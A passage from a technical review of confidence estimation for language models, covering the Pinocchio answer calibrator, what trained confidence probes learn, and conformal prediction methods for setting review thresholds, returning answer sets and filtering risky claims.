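GPT-5-mini's result shows that simply asking another model is not enough. The smallest version of Pinocchio, with 0.8 billion parameters, did about as well as the largest, but more training data helped considerably.

Pinocchio averaged 0.814 on thirteen models absent from its training data. Its lowest score was 0.783, on Claude Opus 4.6, and it scored 0.804 on GPT-6 Astra, which came out after Pinocchio was trained. The score depended heavily on which models supplied the training answers. A version trained only on answers from the four strongest averaged 0.649 on eleven unseen models. Adding answers from GPT-5-mini raised this to 0.778, and adding GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 raised it to 0.814. Some of the gain may come from the extra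 data, but answers from weaker models are still worth including when training a calibrator.

The headline AUROC of 0.863 is too optimistic for most users. The models got 17% of the answers right on one benchmark and 88% on another, so a calibrator given the benchmark's name can rank many answers correctly without assessing them individually. Without the names of the benchmark and the model, the AUROC fell to 0.813. Within single benchmarks it averaged 0.793, ranging from 0.958 on LiveBench, a regularly updated mix of mathematics, coding and reasoning, to 0.557 on the image questions of Humanity's Last Exam. On GPQA Diamond it was 0.653.

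Pinocchio's scores partly reflect whether an answer is correct, not just how difficult the question is. Hayes and colleagues selected 397 questions that some models had answered correctly and others incorrectly. Pinocchio scored 0.726 at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers to the same question, where difficulty is constant. Adding or removing phrases such as "I think" hardly changed its AUROC, so it wasn't just detecting hedging.

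A system that needed 90% of its unchecked answers to be right could release between 27% and 35% of all its answers without human checking, depending on the model. This would save useful work on difficult questions, but people would still have to check most of the answers.

Its probabilities also need correcting. They were less well calibrated on the original test set than stated confidence after isotonic regression, and their ECE was 0.259 on four unseen open models. Correcting them with about 100 graded answers reduced that ECE to 0.058.

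A harder problem is grading the training answers reliably, because many chatbot requests, unlike exam questions, have no reference answer. The training data is also entirely in English, and Pinocchio uses only the first 800 characters of an answer, so mistakes after that point can't affect the score.

It is also unclear how well the calibrator works in an unfamiliar field. When Hayes and colleagues left five benchmarks out of training, the AUROC averaged 0.875 on those five and 0.877 on the others. But the training set still contained similar benchmarks. For example, it included one set of visual mathematics problems when another was left out. Leaving out a whole domain reduced the AUROC, and correcting the probabilities could not restore it.

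### What trained confidence learns

Training a model to predict its own accuracy raises the same question about unfamiliar subjects. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* had found that such predictions transferred only partly to new tasks and were poorly calibrated on them. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated what models learn from this training.

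One study added a linear probe to each of ten small open models and fine-tuned them to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the correct option. The questions covered general science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy.

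The prediction could have reached 0.73 without detecting repeated errors, because a good model is usually right when it is consistent. Yax and colleagues measured consistency as

1 − *H* / log *M*

where *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the *M* options. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of three others, one of which is correct. Its accuracy on that question is 0.01, while its consistency is 0.88. A predictor that follows consistency would be confident in the wrong answer.

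On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and the model reliably chose a wrong option on many of the questions with high predictions. On arithmetic the pattern reversed, with correlations of 0.84 for consistency and 0.99 for accuracy. The arithmetic test problems closely resembled the training problems, while the medical test questions came from separate specialties.

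To check whether similarity to the training data was the reason, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on every dataset. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Predictions also tracked consistency more closely on individual questions that were further from the training data, although the correlation was moderate (0.49). Predictions began to track consistency earlier in training than accuracy, which suggests that consistency is easier to learn.

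The finding fits the results for semantic entropy probes. If consistency is the part of a confidence estimate that carries over to new subjects, a probe trained directly on semantic entropy should do better on them than one trained on correctness. The finding also means that training a model on graded answers from one field probably won't help it detect its repeated errors in another. Yax and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions that the models answered without reasoning, so larger models that reason first may behave differently.

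Pinocchio can't track consistency in the same way, because its input is a single answer, without the other model's probabilities. But it also did worse when Hayes and colleagues removed a whole domain from its training data. For both approaches, the graded answers should come from questions that users ask, even if there are only a few hundred.

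## Choosing a threshold with a guarantee through conformal prediction

A service that sends doubtful answers to a human reviewer has to decide which scores count as doubtful. It can convert each score into a probability and release only the answers rated at least 90% likely to be right.

### Correcting the probabilities

Platt scaling makes this conversion by fitting a logistic curve to labelled answers:

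P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* · *u* + *b*)))

where *u* is the raw score, and the software chooses *a* and *b* to fit the labels. Isotonic regression uses a step function instead. When Hayes and colleagues corrected Pinocchio's probabilities on four unseen models with 100 graded answers, Platt scaling reduced the average calibration error nearly as much as isotonic regression did, to 0.076 against 0.058.

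Platt scaling is still the safer choice for setting a threshold. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), isotonic regression merged about 20 distinct confidence levels into five on average, and sometimes into one, which leaves few possible thresholds. Platt scaling kept every level. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also found isotonic regression unstable on small labelled sets.

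Neither correction guarantees anything about new answers, because the graded answers are only a sample. Suppose 20 of the 100 graded answers score above the threshold. If only 85% of such answers are correct in the long run, at least 18 of a sample of 20 will still be correct about 40% of the time, and the threshold will appear to meet a 90% target that it misses.

### Split conformal prediction

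Conformal prediction sets the threshold by counting labelled examples and adjusting for the sample size. The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a target error rate α and a calibration set of *N* labelled examples not used to train the score.

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case. For each labelled question, the software computes *V*, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. It sorts these values from smallest to largest and takes as its threshold the one in position

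*k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new question, it returns every option for which 1 minus the probability is no higher than the threshold. Coverage is the share of questions for which the returned set contains the right option.

With 99 labelled examples and a 10% error target, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest value. If that value is 0.7, the software returns every option with a probability of at least 0.3. The new question has its own *V*, which is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places among the other 99. It therefore has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the right option. In general, if no scores tie,

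1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*N* + 1)

which is between 90% and 91% here. The proof by Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, gives the exact value, *k*/(*N* + 1), or 90% in this example. If *k* is larger than *N*, the software has to return every option. A 1% error target therefore needs at least 99 labelled examples.

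The proof assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the labelled ones, which means that reordering the cases would not change their joint probability. A random sample of a service's own questions meets this condition as long as the kinds of questions users ask don't change, but exam questions used in place of users' questions probably don't meet it. The proof assumes nothing about the model or the score, so the method reaches its target even with a useless score, though only by returning large sets.

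The 90% is also an average over all possible calibration sets. With a particular set of 99 examples, the long-run coverage is typically about 3 percentage points above or below the target, compared with about 1 point for a set of 999.

### Returning a set of answers

A free-text question comes without a list of options, so the software has to create one by sampling. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, had three small open models write 50 answers to each question, ten for each of five rewordings. The software grouped the answers by meaning and ranked the groups by size, and a conformal threshold determined how many groups to return. The target was 90% coverage on six question sets. Four of the 18 results show the range:

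| Model and question set | Right answer among the samples | Coverage | Average answers returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AmbigInst | 100% | 93.5% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1.82 |
| Ministral-3-8B, PopQA | 48.7% | 48.7% | 3.57 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, SimpleQA | 20.7% | 20.7% | 1.66 |

AmbigInst consists of ambiguous instructions, and the other three sets consist of factual questions. Only two of the 18 combinations reached 90% coverage. In 16 of the 18, coverage equalled the share of questions for which at least one sampled answer was right, so no threshold could have raised it. A larger model helped only a little. Across all six sets, Qwen3-8B produced at least one right answer for 61.1% of questions, and Qwen3-32B did so for 66.0%.

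It is possible to work out in advance which targets are out of reach. If *m* of *n* labelled questions have no right answer among their samples, the lowest error rate the method can guarantee is

(*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1)

With 200 such failures among 999 questions, the lowest possible target is 20.1%. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives this limit without the 1 in the numerator, but the paper's rule for choosing the threshold requires it. The paper tested five models on six question sets, with 20 samples per question. Coverage generally met targets above the limit and missed the others. Drawing more samples lowered the limit, but by less and less.

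For targets beyond the limit, the system can warn that the right answer may be missing. Azizi tested this on 29 combinations of model and question set, counting a warning as a success if the right answer was missing. Coverage averaged 92.4% by this looser standard. But 46% of questions received a warning, and only 57% of the warnings were correct, so the change may not help much when a user wants an answer.

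### Deleting risky claims

For longer answers, the software can keep a single answer and delete the parts most likely to be wrong, a method Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced in 2024. A language model splits the answer into separate factual claims, and each claim gets a score for its risk of being false. The method guarantees that every remaining claim is true in at least a fraction 1 − α of answers.

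To choose the threshold, the software finds the lowest risk score among the false claims in each labelled answer and treats it as that answer's limit. If an answer has four claims with risks of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and only the third is false, the threshold must be below 0.4, which also removes the true claim at 0.7. The software sorts the limits from largest to smallest and uses the one in position *k* as the threshold, deleting every claim with a higher risk. With 99 labelled answers and a 10% error target, *k* is 90.

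A short answer can count as a single claim, which the software either releases or withholds. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a withheld answer counts as free of errors. If the software withholds 60 of 100 answers and 10 of the 40 it releases are wrong, it meets a 90% target, but a quarter of the answers users see are wrong. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports how often non-empty answers are correct. This figure is worth reporting whenever the method is used.

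How much text remains depends mostly on the score and on how the method combines the scores of different claims. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, compared three methods on the same medical answers, written mainly by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One was the original method with its single threshold, and another was a 2024 method by Cherian, Gibbs and Candès that adapts the threshold to the answer. All three were within one percentage point of the target coverage, but they kept very different shares of the claims:

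| Target coverage | Single threshold | Adapted threshold | Noh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |

The new method has three large language models estimate the probability that each claim is true, and takes a weighted average of their estimates. It then multiplies these averages together, starting with the most probable claim, and keeps claims as long as the product stays at or above the threshold. With averages of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the products are 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.51, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps three claims. The guarantee concerns the chance that all the kept claims are true, which the product estimates. The original method bases its threshold on a single false claim in each answer, so one badly scored claim can make the threshold much stricter. Part of the gain comes from using three models, because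 they miss different errors.

Filtering mathematical reasoning is more complicated because a step is worth keeping only if the steps it depends on remain. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) tested a method for this on GPT-5-mini's solutions, averaging 7.3 claims each, to 202 competition problems. Before filtering, 81% of the solutions were free of errors. With a 95% target, the method raised this to 95.6% but kept only 2.31 claims per solution. It learned its score from 30 features, such as a claim's position in the argument. Scoring claims by how often they recur in other samples kept 1.44 claims per solution and reached 94.9%.

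The recurrence score did especially badly on correct but unusual reasoning. One solution used Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients, and GPT-5-mini rarely used that approach again. Filtering with the recurrence score deleted all 12 of the solution's correct claims, while filtering with the learned score kept nine. For targets of 98% and 99%, the labelled sets were too small, so the method deleted every claim.

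These results make claim filtering hard to recommend for explanations or proofs, where the few sentences left may be of little use. It makes more sense for lists of separate facts, if the score is good.

### Uneven coverage and changing questions

A guarantee on average coverage can hold even when coverage is low on hard questions. If coverage is 60% on the hardest fifth of questions and 97.5% on the others, the average is still 90%.

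Rubashevskii and colleagues found a milder version of this when they filtered long answers on eight topics with a single threshold and an 80% coverage target. For Gemma-3 12B, coverage was 87.7% on films but 65.1% on artworks. To correct this, they trained a small network to predict from the question how strict the threshold should be, and divided the scores by this prediction before computing the conformal threshold. Coverage then ranged from 77.7% to 81.4% across the topics.

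The adaptive method keeps the guarantee on average but not for each topic. It also uses some of the labelled answers to train the network, and its coverage varied more between random splits of the data. A separate threshold for each topic was slightly more accurate and does give a guarantee for each topic, but it requires knowing every question's topic and having enough labels for each topic. None of these methods solved the problem of lost text. The single threshold deleted between 79% and 90% of claims, depending on the topic and model, and the adaptive method deleted about as many overall.

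A change in the questions or the model is more serious because it removes even the average guarantee. When Chen and colleagues filtered Qwen3-4B's answers using a threshold computed from GPT-4's answers, coverage fell below the target, most of all on mathematics. Coverage dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. It recovered only when the calibration set contained enough similar false claims, and the filter then left many more answers empty.

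Reweighting the labelled examples can help when the mix of questions has changed but nothing else has. Noh and colleagues put easier medical questions in the calibration set and harder ones in the test set. With an 80% target, coverage in three risk groups was 68%, 65% and 77%. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart, and used it to resample the calibration set to resemble the test set. Coverage changed to 76%, 84% and 75%, which is closer to the target overall but still too low in two groups. The correction needs no labels for the new questions, but it can't account for a new kind of error on questions that look the same as before. Regularly grading a random sample of recent answers would reveal such a change.

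### Where the cost lies

The conformal step takes almost no time, because it only compares scores with a stored threshold. In a test by Noh and colleagues on biographies, computing the thresholds took a one-time 3.24 seconds. Scoring the claims took 1.20 seconds per answer, or ten minutes for 500 answers, compared with 3.25 seconds per answer for a score based on repeated sampling.

Claim filtering also needs a language model to split each answer into claims and, in some systems, to join the remaining claims into readable text. Scoring the claims can take less computation when a reference text is available. Chen and colleagues found that a 184-million-parameter version of DeBERTa did about as well as much larger language models at checking claims against the reference. By their operation counts, gpt-oss-20b needs about 29 times as much computation as DeBERTa for the same number of tokens,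 although they report a reduction of more than 100 times in their abstract.

Labelling is the main expense before launch. Rubashevskii and colleagues used 300 answers for each of eight topics, with more than 20 claims per answer, or roughly 50,000 labels per model. They labelled the claims with GPT-4o and compared its labels with human judgments on only 40 claims. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of these labels, because a false claim that the labeller accepts counts as true. Most of GPT-4o's mistakes in that check were rejections of correct claims, which make the filter delete more text than necessary.
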